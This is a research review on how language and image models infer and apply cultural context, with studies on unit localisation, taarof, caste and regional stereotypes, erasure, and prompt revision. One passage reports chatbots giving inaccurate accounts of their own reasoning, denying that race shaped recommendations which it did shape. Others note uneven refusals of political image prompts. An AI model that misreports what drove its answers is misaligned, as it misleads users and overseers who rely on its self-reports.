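People often reveal where they live without naming the country. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests whether models use such cues. Its dataset, CAPRI, contains 4,992 conversations covering ten countries. Most ask about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price. For example, a user might mention buying a thermometer from Fnac, a French retailer, and then ask what temperature a thermometer in a picture shows. A French user should get 40 °C and an American 104 °F. The researchers chose units because each country has standard ones and adapting them to the user is relatively safe.

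Ideally, a model would weigh each possible background by how likely it is:

P(°C) = P(°C for a French user) × P(user is French) + P(°C for an American user) × P(user is American)

Suppose the cues make it 90 percent likely that the user is French and 10 percent likely that the user is American. If the model always uses Celsius for French users and never for Americans, it should answer in Celsius with probability 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

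With no cues about the user's background, the models could hardly ever identify it, and they chose the right unit 30 to 60 percent of the time, partly because metric units are a good guess for most countries. One cue raised recognition of the background to about 80 percent, and two made it almost perfect. The choice of unit improved much more slowly, even though the prompt asked for an answer suited to the user.

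When the researchers told the models to reason in steps, first working out the user's background and then answering, the best models chose units about as accurately as they recognised backgrounds. Step-by-step reasoning without this instruction helped less, and smaller models still had a gap between the two even with it. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in translation, where results improved when a model first listed and explained the culture-specific items in a sentence. So at least part of the failure is that models don't connect two facts they already have.

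The only commercial model in the CAPRI experiments was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google designed for speed, so the gap may be smaller in the strongest current models. The cues were usually clear to people. When the cues pointed outside the United States, people who took the chatbot's role chose the expected unit more than 85 percent of the time.

### Taarof

The country alone usually determines the unit of measurement, but many customs also depend on who is talking to whom. Taarof is an Iranian system of ritual politeness in which people may make an offer only out of courtesy, or decline one they mean to accept. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 450 role-play scenarios that native Persian speakers had reviewed.

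In one scenario, an Iranian taxi driver ends a ride by telling the passenger, "Be my guest this time." The offer is a courtesy, and the passenger is supposed to turn it down and insist on paying. A model that plays the passenger and simply thanks the driver, however warmly, has misunderstood the offer by taking it literally.

A rule to refuse every offer would not work either. If a boss gets up to pour coffee and offers an employee a cup, the employee should decline at first. But if an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, declining could seem disrespectful.

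Where taarof was expected, the models got 34 to 42 percent of the scenarios right, compared with 81.8 percent for native speakers and 42.3 percent for people with no Iranian background. The models scored 76 to 93 percent where taarof was out of place, but this is weak evidence of understanding, because a model that took every offer at face value would also do well there. Being polite in general did not ensure that a reply followed taarof. An automatic classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent met Iranian expectations.

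The models had some of the knowledge they seemed to lack. Translating the scenarios into Persian raised DeepSeek V3's score where taarof was expected from 36.6 to 68.6 percent. Llama 3 8B's score rose from 37.2 to 57.6 percent with 12 worked examples in the prompt, and to 59.0 percent with further training on acceptable answers. Training on pairs of better and worse answers, a form of preference tuning, raised it to 79.5 percent, close to the native speakers' score. The test scenarios were new to the trained model but came from the same collection as its training scenarios. Each covers only one reply, while real taarof can go back and forth several times.

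A model can also give the correct reply for the wrong reason. In one restaurant scenario, a woman offers to pay and GPT-4o insists on paying, as taarof requires, but the reason it gives is that in "our culture" the man pays. Taarof requires the same insistence regardless of the other person's gender, and the scenario never stated that the model was playing a man.

### How much of the failure is missing knowledge

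Models are better at answering questions about a custom than at acting on it. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gave three models everyday situations from 75 countries. When the prompt named the country, the models picked the documented custom from two options 76 to 87 percent of the time. When they wrote advice, it followed the custom 58 to 75 percent of the time. The question bank in *TALES* shows the same gap in stories.

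Models can recognise a taboo when asked about it and still violate it in practice. In China, for example, giving a man a green hat implies that his wife is unfaithful. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on more than 2,000 taboos, first through direct questions and then through ordinary-looking requests that hid the same taboos. In English, GPT-4o-mini recognised the taboo but failed to respect it in 68 percent of cases. That figure relies on a generous measure of knowledge, which implies that the model recognised 95 percent of the taboos even though it answered only 76 percent of the direct questions correctly. Training a small model only on requests with hidden taboos cut violations from 67.5 to 22 percent, but it also made the model overreact to sensitive words regardless of context. Adding questions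 based on the World Values Survey to the training reduced this overreaction.

A model may also fail to apply a custom it knows because the prompt contradicts it. In Indonesia, people usually put a wrapped present aside to open later. Arif and colleagues added false statements to their prompts, such as that Indonesians open gifts immediately. The share of answers that followed the real custom fell to between 16 and 43 percent, lower than when the prompts gave no information at all. In cases where Llama 3.1 8B gave the right advice when told only the country, it still did so 25.5 percent of the time after the researchers added the false statement. When they blocked the later parts of the computation from accessing the statement, the figure rose to 88.9 percent, which shows that the model still had the knowledge.

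How the prompt presented a claim mattered more than whether the claim was true. When the prompt attributed a false claim to a guide to local customs, the models gave the right advice at most 7.5 percent of the time. When the user expressed doubt about the claim, they gave the right advice 43 to 91 percent of the time. Chatbots that look up documents could therefore repeat errors from an outdated travel guide, because the models defer to text labeled as a guide. After Arif and colleagues trained the models on examples of false claims, the models resisted such claims at least 85 percent of the time. However, they also followed true statements slightly less often, so a trained model might dismiss someone who correctly describes a custom of their own community.

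In other cases the models' knowledge is poor. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared estimates from four frontier models with survey ratings of 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated the differences between societies. For many scenarios, their estimates only weakly indicated which societies found the behaviour more acceptable, though they did better on kissing and flirting. Prompts in the local language helped modestly. Better prompting can fix the choice of Celsius or Fahrenheit, but for many social norms the models also need better information.

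### Whether a model should infer a culture at all

Under CAPRI, a model fails if it recognises a user's background but ignores it, but using that background may be a mistake when people ask where to live or study. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) sent chatbots about 120,000 invented requests for recommendations of American universities or neighbourhoods. Some of the invented users stated their race. Others only wrote in a dialect or mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities.

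The chatbots' recommendations shifted towards places where more people of the inferred race lived or studied, even when the user had not stated a race. Dialect had a small effect, while activities and organisations associated with a race had a consistent one. The chatbots also gave misleading accounts of what they had done. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that race had played no part, the neighbourhoods it suggested to Black users were still on average 17.1 percent Black, compared with 12.5 percent when the request contained no cue about race. In cities where minority residents were long shut out of housing in many areas, even a modest shift is worrying, especially if the user does not know about it.

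Models can also infer a user's identity incorrectly. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) simulated conversations about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people associate with particular groups, such as miso soup with Asian users. Three models inferred identities from these cues, and for some groups the cues outweighed what the user had stated. For example, a model could internally represent a user as a woman after he said he was male and then discussed clothing design.

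But a model that never infers a user's background falls back on its default culture. Kantharuban and colleagues found that White users got similar recommendations whether or not they revealed their race, while other users had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that reflected their race. Banning inference would leave the users whom the default fits worst having to provide this extra information.

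The two positions conflict less if we distinguish between kinds of question. The right units usually depend on where a person lives, and a wrong guess does little harm. The right neighbourhood depends on what the person wants, which can't be inferred from their race, and a wrong guess can narrow their options without their noticing. Kantharuban and colleagues want chatbots to disclose when they have used an inferred identity and to let users control it. Gohari Sadr and colleagues likewise would rather give users a choice than assume their demographics.

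Asking the user is the most direct way to give them that control, and it can supply the explicit context that models use best. But a chatbot that asked about everything would be tiresome, and a user who answers by naming a country may get a more clichéd story. It is usually better to ask about the decision at hand than about the user's identity. The woman from Ahmedabad who lives in Leicester does not need to explain her background to get an oven temperature in Celsius. A chatbot helping with her daughter's invitation could ask whether she would like a blessing and, if so, which one. It has more reason to ask when her question is about her health, since the question may imply a norm that she never states.

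## Stereotypes and errors in generated text

Naming a country tends to make a model's stories about it more alike, partly because of how the model chooses words. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called the temperature, *T*, controls how strongly the pick favours likely words. Before picking, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, while a lower temperature shifts probability from unlikely words to likely ones.

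Suppose that in the training text, families in Chennai drink filter coffee in 60 percent of breakfast scenes, tea in 30 percent and something else in 10 percent. At a temperature of 0.7, the model will generate coffee in 69 percent of scenes, tea in 26 percent and something else in 5 percent. If a story has five independent details with the same odds, the chance that all five are the most common version rises from 8 to 16 percent. In real stories the details are not independent. Each word depends on the words before it, so one stock detail probably makes others more likely. *The Algorithmic Unconscious* (2026), a theoretical essay, argues that favoring frequent patterns in this way can unintentionally erase minority dialects and rare customs.

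### Markedness

What writers mention and omit also skews training text. Linguists call a form marked when something extra sets it apart from a default. Most English plurals, for example, add an *-s* to the singular. Social groups can be marked too. American writers often mention a person's race only if the person is not White. Markedness here is the extent to which writers or models describe a group as a departure from an unstated norm.

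Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, looked for stereotypes in text generated by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself" and collected 2,700 self-descriptions covering 15 combinations of race and gender. For each word, they calculated the difference between its log-odds of appearing in one group's descriptions and in the default group's, then divided that difference by its uncertainty. They kept words that scored above 1.96, a conventional cut-off for statistical significance. A word counted as typical of Asian women only if it passed this test against both White people and men.

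The words that distinguished descriptions of White people were mostly plain terms for colouring, such as "blonde" and "freckles". For several other groups, they included "culture", "heritage" and "proud". Descriptions of Asian women used "petite" and "delicate", and those of Black women repeatedly used "strength" and "resilience". In stories, the only distinctive words for the default groups, apart from the group labels, were "town" and "shop", while stories about Asians featured martial arts.

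Nearly all of the words that distinguish the generated descriptions of particular groups are compliments, so a filter that looks for insults would miss them. The generated descriptions also contained more words from a published list of stereotypes than descriptions that people wrote for the same prompts, but the only listed words that appeared were flattering or neutral, such as "tall" and "athletic". Cheng and colleagues suspect that some compliments came from attempts to remove bias. For example, "independent" was distinctive only in GPT-3.5's descriptions of women, which implies that independence is worth remarking on in a woman. The researchers chose White and male as the defaults in advance and drew on American stereotypes, so their word lists are a poor guide to other countries.

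### Caste

American lists of stereotypes leave out caste, the hereditary ranking of social groups in India and neighbouring countries. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests for caste stereotypes with an established type of question. In an invented example, a passage mentions two job applicants from different castes, and the question is which one is bad at arithmetic. The ambiguous version does not contain the answer, so the model should reply that nobody can tell. A second version supplies the answer. A score near 0 means the model does not lean towards the stereotype, and a higher score means it leans more strongly.

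When ambiguous passages hinted at caste only through characteristics that people associate with it, the models with downloadable weights had an average bias score of 0.60, the highest for any kind of identity in the test. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71. Among commercial models, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.15. Both are small, cheap models, so their makers' strongest models may score differently. Stating the caste outright lowered the bias but did not remove it. GPT-OSS-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model, still scored 0.41. When the passage supplied the answer, scores for hinted caste fell to between 0.03 and 0.14. The models therefore used the stereotype mainly to fill in missing information, and story prompts also leave information for them to fill in.

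*AMBEDKAR* (2025) had models fill in blanks in sentences about Indian society. DeepSeek V3 favoured dominant castes such as Brahmins and Banias, and under-represented Valmikis and Chamars, two communities that higher castes long treated as untouchable. But some of the test sentences are poor evidence of prejudice. In one, the model must name the group that formed India's nobility by virtue of physical power, and "Kshatriyas", the traditional warrior class, counts as a biased completion. A model with no tendency to rank people by caste could still give that answer because it has learned what the hierarchy was.

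A low bias score can be misleading too. *AmchiBias* (2026) gave five language models pairs of sentences about people in Goa that differed only in the group mentioned, and checked whether the models favoured the stereotyped sentence. An unbiased model would do so 50 percent of the time. In English, the figure for caste was between 53.5 and 67.3 percent. In Konkani, Goa's main language, it fell to 51.5 percent for one model and below 45 percent for two others. These are older models, and they may not have recognised Konkani caste names, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin.

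### Seven kinds of error in Indian stories

Questions and fill-in-the-blank tests can detect only the stereotypes that a researcher thought to include. For *TALES*, Bhagat and colleagues instead asked people to read whole stories about places they knew and mark whatever was wrong. They began with nine people in three focus groups and 15 in individual surveys, who read GPT-4 stories about festivals, weddings, childhood or daily life in their own region. The researchers sorted the comments under 18 labels, then grouped the labels into seven categories.

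| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Cultural inaccuracy | Stalls near the Golden Temple in Amritsar sell chicken tikka, although selling meat there would break religious custom |
| Unlikely scenario | The streets of Pune are decorated for one couple's wedding |
| Cliché | A South Indian household wakes to filter coffee, although many people there prefer tea |
| Oversimplification | Wedding floor art in Kolkata is "rangoli", a general Indian term, and not *alpana*, the local one |
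| Factual error | A boy rides a camel into the desert at the edge of Jodhpur, where there is no desert |
| Linguistic inaccuracy | An aunt is called "Phuphaji", which means the husband of one's father's sister |
| Logical error | The priest at a temple in Trivandrum is called Father Thomas |

Clichés and oversimplifications are often thick errors, in which no single statement is false. One participant said of the stories, "I would say the writer is not from India."

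In the main study, 108 annotators from 71 cities, towns and villages each read five stories set in their own area. The 540 stories came from six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were in English or one of 13 Indian languages. The annotators marked 2,925 errors, an average of 5.4 per story, and found at least one in 88 percent of the stories.

The 88 percent figure includes misspellings and plot holes as well as cultural mistakes. Only one person read each story, so it is unknown how often another reader from the same place would have agreed. The researchers also did not ask annotators to mark stories by human writers, some of which would surely have contained errors too. The comparisons between groups of stories are more informative than the overall figure.

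Stories in languages with a moderate amount of digital text, such as Hindi and Tamil, had 56 percent more errors than stories in English. Stories in languages with less digital text, such as Odia and Sindhi, had about four times as many errors as those in English. Most of the increase came from bad spelling, grammar and word choice. Cultural inaccuracies fell from 0.8 per story in English to 0.4 in the languages with the least text, because those stories mentioned fewer local foods, customs and objects. Stories set in places with fewer than 100,000 people had about one more error than stories set in cities of a million or more, and the largest increases were in cultural and factual errors. Consistent with this pattern, Bhagat and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on less text about these smaller places.

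A model can make fewer errors by including fewer cultural details, so error counts alone can be misleading. Llama 3.3 made the fewest errors, 3.5 per story, but also mentioned the fewest culturally specific items, about 46. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 3.9 errors per story but mentioned about 87 such items. Readers also found its stories the easiest to relate to, rating them 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for Llama's.

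### Why the models got wrong what they could answer

To find out whether the models lacked the relevant knowledge, Bhagat and colleagues turned the marked errors into 1,683 questions. GPT-4.1 drafted the questions, and people from the regions checked and corrected them. For example, one annotator objected to *pakhala*, a dish of fermented rice, being served at an Odia wedding feast, and the resulting question was which of three dishes people do not usually serve at such feasts. On average, the six models correctly answered 76.9 percent of the questions in English and 59.8 percent of those in Indian languages.

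A model could score well on average and still fail on the points it got wrong in its stories, so the researchers also scored each model on the questions that came from its own errors. In English, Llama 3.3 answered 86.7 percent correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.0 percent and GPT-4.1 75.7 percent. Lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the errors in English stories.

The questions are in some ways easier than the stories, because about 43 percent of the English ones were true-or-false or multiple choice, and a model could get some of those right by guessing. Only 28 percent of the questions in Indian languages were of these types, which may explain part of the gap between the two scores. Missing knowledge also matters more in Indian languages, where Aya correctly answered only 36.5 percent of the questions about its own errors.

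A question also makes clear which fact is relevant. A model asked about dishes at an Odia wedding has to consider whether *pakhala* belongs there, but when writing the wedding scene it can continue the sentence with any famous Odia dish, and *pakhala* is a likely one. This resembles the explicit–implicit gap, except that here the prompt had already named the place. The prompts may have increased the errors by asking for elements such as unfamiliar traditions or a hero from the character's culture, which encourages a model to pile up well-known symbols. Bhagat and colleagues do not determine the cause. One direct test would be to ask each model to find the mistakes in its own story.

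### Erasure by omission and by simplification

Readers can mark only what a story contains, so a study like *TALES* provides little evidence about places that models never mention. Media scholars call it cultural erasure when newspapers or television leave a community out or show it only as a shallow caricature. Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to two of Google's earlier models in *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, measuring omission and simplification separately.

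To study simplification, Qadri and colleagues had PaLM write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities, and raters noted the themes in each one. Nine of the ten cities whose descriptions dealt least with culture were in Africa or Asia, as were seven of the ten whose descriptions dealt most with the economy. Only 21 percent of the descriptions of African cities touched on culture. One of the five prompts asked directly about a city's culture and produced 20 percent of the descriptions, so either the model hardly ever raised culture unprompted for African cities, or the raters missed it. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the raters, 11 contractors in India, may not have known the places well enough.

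To test for omission, the researchers prompted PaLM 2 to recommend a city to visit based on an interest such as art, museums or a spiritual journey. Its 280 answers named no city in eight of the world's 22 sub-regions, including West, East and Central Africa. Southern Europe appeared in 49 percent of the answers. London was the only Northern European city named, and Paris made up 94 percent of the mentions of Western Europe. Southern Asia appeared mainly in answers about spiritual journeys, so a region could be included and still be simplified.

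The researchers classify another eight regions as minimally represented because each appeared in fewer than 10 percent of answers. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) identifies this threshold as part of the study's working definition of erasure. The threshold is demanding because answers covered only about 2.4 regions each on average, so an equal spread would have put each region in just 11 percent of them. Southern Asia, at 8.9 percent, was not far below that. The complete absence of some regions is much stronger evidence, since an equal spread would have given West Africa about 30 mentions.

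A model can also erase cultural detail when it rewrites a person's text. *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026) measured how many cultural markers survived when models reworked texts in different varieties of English. Across 22,350 outputs, the models removed about 10 percent of the markers, often while keeping the meaning. Honorifics and polite forms disappeared nearly twice as often as vocabulary items. Telling the models to preserve such features reduced the loss by 29 percent without harming the meaning. Biderman and colleagues point out that tests of finished models do not explain where in training such failures begin.

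### Chatbots on Black and Indigenous Brazilians

*Que Brasil a IA conhece?* (Franco, December 2026), an article for a Brazilian news site, reported on a study in which a chatbot mistook an artist for a musician. The same mistake appears in *Grandes Modelos de Linguagem e a Educação das Relações Étnico-Raciais* (Silva, 2025), which reports an experiment for Instituto Alana, a Brazilian children's rights organisation. Brazilian law requires schools to teach Afro-Brazilian and Indigenous history and culture, so Silva tested seven chatbots on tasks a teacher might set. The chatbots included ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and two Brazilian services, all in the free versions available in September 2025.

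Silva asked each chatbot five times for one musical artist from every Brazilian state, then repeated the request for Black artists and for Indigenous artists. When Silva did not specify a group, 77 percent of the response segments contained at least one error. Amazônia IA, for example, placed Banda Eva, a group from Bahia, in the southern state of Santa Catarina. For Black artists, the figure was 87.5 percent. For Indigenous artists, it was 98 percent according to Silva's summary and 100 percent according to Instituto Alana's *O algoritmo que discrimina* (2026), a digest of the study. Meta AI, for instance, listed Daiara Tukano, an Indigenous visual artist, as a musician. Because a single error was enough for a segment to count, the share of artists that the chatbots got wrong must be lower than these figures.

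In 29 percent of responses for the North, which contains most of the Brazilian Amazon, some chatbots reported finding no Indigenous artist. Maritaca AI, the other Brazilian service, replied to one request that no information was available.

In a second test, Silva asked for a lesson plan on the professions of the future that included one Brazilian professional as an example. The 35 answers named 23 different people when the request specified no group, 20 when it asked for a Black professional and only 8 when it asked for an Indigenous one. In two services, every Black example was a historical figure, such as Zumbi dos Palmares, who led a seventeenth-century community of people who had escaped slavery. Instituto Alana points out that this did not happen when the request specified no group. But only the requests for Black and Indigenous professionals included an instruction to consider each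 people's contribution to Brazilian history, which may explain many of the historical figures. The instruction does not explain why the Indigenous list was so much shorter than the Black one, since both requests contained it.

In the last test, Silva asked the chatbots for five objects, instruments or buildings to show in a mathematics lesson. None of the 35 answers to the general request included anything from African, Afro-Brazilian or Indigenous culture. When Silva asked for such objects specifically, the chatbots supplied some, but they had invented a few of them.

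## Stereotypes in generated images

An image generator has to supply many details that a writer can leave out. A story can mention a house in Cairo without describing it, but a picture has to show the house's shape, the street and the weather. The system fills in whatever details the request doesn't specify, in several stages.

In many commercial image generators, a language model first rewrites the user's request, usually adding a lot of detail. Users rarely see this stage, which is called prompt revision. The revised text then goes through the two parts of an ordinary image generator, the text encoder and the image model. A safety filter may also refuse the request.

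The table shows some of the prompt revisions that Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) collected from OpenAI and Google systems for *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They submitted the Egyptian requests in Arabic and the Finnish requests in Finnish.

| Request | System | Some of the details added |
|---|---|---|
| A couple | Imagen 4 | A man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset |
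| An opposition politician in Australia | DALL-E 3 | The Sydney Opera House, and a koala in a eucalyptus tree |
| A person doing sports in Egypt | DALL-E 3 | The Nile, with the pyramids behind |
| A lawyer in Finland | GPT-Image 1.5 | Snow-dusted buildings and a hint of the Finnish flag |

In the Australian example, the koala was already in the text before the image model drew anything. The later stages can add more such details. A text encoder may link the word "Australia", or even the language of the request, with certain kinds of scene, and the image model may draw whatever most often accompanied such words in its training captions. Users typically cannot turn revision off, and they can read the revised text only through companies' programming interfaces. Around March 2026, xAI stopped returning the revised text through its interface, so outsiders can no longer check its revisions.

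### The audits of 2023

Two early studies looked only at finished pictures. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) had Stable Diffusion, a popular downloadable generator, make 100 pictures each of household objects such as front doors and kitchens, without naming a place. They then requested the same objects in North America, Asia and Africa, converted every picture into a list of numbers, and averaged the lists for each continent. When no place was named, 99 percent of the front doors and 96 percent of the kitchens were closest to the North American average.

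These figures may overstate how American the default was. The comparison included no European average, so a picture of a door in France could have counted as North American. The pictures for Africa also tended to show poverty, so a picture of a modern kitchen in Nairobi might have been closer to the North American average than to the African one.

Explicitly requesting the opposite of a stereotype often failed. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for an African man and his mansion, Stable Diffusion still drew a simple or dilapidated house. When they asked for a wealthy African man, it put him in a suit but did not improve the house. An ordinary web image search did find photographs of African men in front of ornate houses. OpenAI's safeguards against bias in DALL-E varied the skin tones of people in different jobs, but an African man's house still looked more worn than an American's. The researchers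 deliberately chose striking examples, so the mansion and suit images do not show how often such failures happened.

For *AI's Regimes of Representation*, Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 participants who had lived in or studied Pakistan, India or Bangladesh. The participants suggested prompts and then discussed the pictures that four models produced. Some pictures missed the subject altogether. Heer Ranjha is a love story about a couple from rural Punjab, but DALL-E drew one man who looked to a participant like a north Indian monarch. Other pictures reduced a place to a cliché. When asked for people spending their day in Peshawar, the models drew dusty streets, and a participant noted that the city's markets, frescoes and old woodwork were missing.

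A third kind of failure was to substitute a more dominant culture, not always a Western one. A request for a house of worship produced American-looking churches, but pictures for Bangladesh's Language Day contained Hindi writing. Pakistani and Bangladeshi participants complained that the pictures used India to represent all of South Asia. Indian participants had a similar complaint about upper-caste, north Indian culture representing India. When the researchers requested a Dalit family (from the communities at the bottom of the caste hierarchy) celebrating the festival of Diwali, the pictures showed an upper-caste celebration.

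All the participants spoke English, 17 of them were academics, and each reviewed only four or five prompts. The study is therefore good evidence of the kinds of failure that occur but not of how common they are. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies. Neither study could show which stage of a system had introduced a stereotype, which a developer needs to know to decide what to fix.

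### What prompt revision adds

Urman and colleagues examined the revised text itself. Their test set, WORLDVIEW, starts with 280 short English prompts about everyday subjects, such as "a living room", that do not name a place. It also includes a version of each prompt for 31 pairs of place and language. The version for Italy, for example, asks in Italian for a living room in Italy. Switzerland appears three times, in German, French and Italian. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the researchers sent all 8,960 prompts, in 15 languages, to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image 1.5.

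The first score measures markedness, which here means how far naming a place moves the revised text away from the version with no place:

markedness = 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e*₁)

Here *e*₀ is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the revised prompt without a place, and *e*₁ is the list for the revised prompt with a place. The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and falls as the meanings diverge. If the cosine is 0.75, for example, the markedness is 0.25. The score for a context is the average over its prompts.

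The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, at up to 0.47, and contexts in the Middle East and North Africa scored nearly as high. A high score is not necessarily a fault, since a living room in Cairo should differ from one in Ohio. Language may explain part of the pattern, because the prompt version that named no place was always in English, but it cannot explain all of it, since Germany, with prompts in German, scored lower than Australia or India, with prompts in English.

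The second score measures flattening using only the words that the revision added. A word scores high on distinctiveness for a context if the revisions add it often there and rarely elsewhere. Words in the top quarter of each system's distinctiveness scores count as distinctive.

prevalence = distinctive words ÷ all the different words added for that context

spread = prompts with at least one of the ten most distinctive words ÷ all prompts

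flattening = (prevalence + spread) ÷ 2

Suppose 18 percent of the words added for a country are distinctive, and at least one of the top ten appears in 252 of its 280 revised prompts. The prevalence is then 0.18, the spread is 252 ÷ 280 = 0.90, and the flattening score is their average, 0.54.

The Swiss and Nordic contexts were the most flattened. Swedish-language prompts for Finland reached 0.55 in GPT-Image, and all three Swiss contexts scored above 0.48 in every system. The revisions added words such as "snow", "pine" and "birch" to Finnish prompts even when the subject was advertising, politics or family life, and added "alps" and "chalet" to Swiss prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

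Urman and colleagues summarise their findings as a bias against non-Western and non-Anglophone contexts. The flattening scores do not fit that summary well, since two rich Western countries had the worst scores and some Arabic-speaking contexts were heavily marked but only moderately flattened. Landscape may partly explain this, because a snowy forest or a mountain can go behind almost any subject, while a dish or a festival suits only some. For China and Ukraine, for example, the revisions used a larger share of distinctive words, but mostly for relevant prompts.

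The ranking also depends on how the score combines its two parts. The researchers write that only high prevalence together with high spread indicates flattening, but a simple average lets a very high spread make up for a low prevalence. A geometric mean (the square root of the two parts' product) would reduce this effect. It would lower the example above from 0.54 to 0.40, putting it behind a country with 0.50 on both parts, whose score would not change. The spread alone is easier to interpret. In the Swiss and Nordic contexts, at least one of the same ten words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of the revised prompts.

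A flattening score does not measure offence or harm. Saudi Arabian prompts got "desert" and "thobe" (a long robe), Egyptian ones "pyramid", and Mexican ones "mariachi" and "cactus". The researchers decided for themselves which words were stereotypes, and people from the places concerned might disagree. In DALL-E 3, the most distinctive words for Australia included "aboriginal" and "boomerang". The score counts only words missing from the original request, so the revisions were bringing in Indigenous people and objects that the request had not mentioned. (A later section covers the imitation of Indigenous art.)

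Refusals were also uneven. DALL-E 3 refused 72 percent of the political prompts about China, 66 percent of those about Taiwan and half of those about Russia, but less than 17 percent of those about English-speaking contexts. Imagen 4 refused none. GPT-Image 1.5 refused no more than 20 percent in any subject area, and its refusals did not differ strongly between places.

### Whether the revisions change the pictures

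An image model might draw a kangaroo for Australia whether or not the revised prompt mentions one. To test this, Urman and colleagues used SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, two downloadable models that don't revise prompts. They gave each model the original prompts and GPT-Image's revised versions, with all other settings the same. Another model described each picture in words, and the researchers compared the descriptions.

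The revised prompts produced many more national symbols. In Flux's pictures for the United Kingdom, the share of descriptions containing "jack", as in Union Jack, rose from 12 to 40 percent, and the share containing "rain" rose from 0 to 9 percent. For Australia, the share containing "desert" rose from 0 to 14 percent. Across the four contexts tested, 13 to 15 words became significantly more common with each model, and only one or two became rarer. The same model generated both sets of pictures, so its own associations cannot explain the increase.

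India was a partial exception because the image models drew people with a bindi (a mark on the forehead) or a dhoti (a wrapped lower garment) even with the original prompts. The revisions added other clichés, including marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Fixing the revision stage would therefore solve only part of the problem for India.

The pictures also became more marked, significantly so in all four contexts with Flux and in all but India with SDXL. This is weaker evidence of stereotyping than the word counts, because revision adds details of every kind, and any of them can make a picture less like the one for the plain prompt. With Flux, the typical increase was largest for the United States, although its revised text was the least marked.

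Flattening also rose, by 52 percent for Flux's pictures of the United Kingdom. But some of this experiment's published scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. They appear to be sums, so they are not comparable with the 0.54 in the example.

The experiment covers four English-speaking contexts (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India) and one revision system. The researchers chose the language model that did the revising, GPT-5.4 nano, which is small. The effect could be larger or smaller in Imagen, or with a stronger model. A follow-up tested Switzerland, one of the most flattened places. Revising English prompts that ended in "in Switzerland" added fondue and lederhosen to the pictures, although lederhosen are more typical of Bavaria and Austria. Translating the prompts into German, French or Italian without revising them also changed the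 pictures, but did not add such clichés.

Stereotypes in the commercial systems' images also have sources other than prompt revision. On average, 33 to 46 percent of the most distinctive words in descriptions of these images were also among the most distinctive words in the revised prompts. The text encoder or the image model probably introduced much of the rest.

### How the language of the request changes the picture

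Two versions of a request that mean the same thing should produce similar pictures in any language. To test this, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, asked seven downloadable models for people with 171 cultural identities, in 14 languages. A typical prompt was "A photo of a German person". The researchers then measured whether each picture owed more to the identity or to the language:

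score = cos(picture, average for the identity) − cos(picture, average for the language)

For a Finnish prompt for a picture of a German person, the first average covers all pictures of Germans, whatever the prompt language, and the second covers all pictures from Finnish prompts, whatever the identity. If the picture's cosine similarities to these averages were 0.60 and 0.66, the score would be −0.06, and the picture would look more like a typical result of a Finnish prompt than a typical picture of a German.

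Six of the seven models had a negative average score, with Stable Diffusion XL the lowest at −0.048. The models often responded to Finnish prompts with people in snowy forests, and Stable Diffusion drew trees in more than 68 percent of its pictures for these prompts. Some effects looked more like malfunctions than stereotypes. When the researchers prompted Kandinsky 2.1 in Chinese, the descriptions of about a quarter of its pictures mentioned blood. Kandinsky 3 often produced dreamlike scenes and butterflies when prompted in languages it had not been trained on.

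Holtermann and colleagues traced part of the effect to the text encoder by generating pictures from its intermediate layers in two models. The language of the prompt had only a slight influence on pictures from the early layers and usually a stronger one on pictures from the later layers. The researchers suggest that an encoder with too little training in a language relies on how the text looks when it fails to extract the meaning.

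The score matched the majority judgment of three human judges for 74 percent of a sample of pictures. The researchers report that six models had a strong language effect in at least two languages. But they defined "strong" as the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some combinations were bound to qualify.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the opposite problem in *Where Culture Fades*. When they gave two multilingual models plain requests in many languages, such as "a traditional building" in Turkish, the pictures often looked culturally neutral or typical of English-speaking countries. Naming the culture in the prompt helped considerably, so the models had learned what such buildings look like. This resembles the explicit–implicit localization gap in language models.

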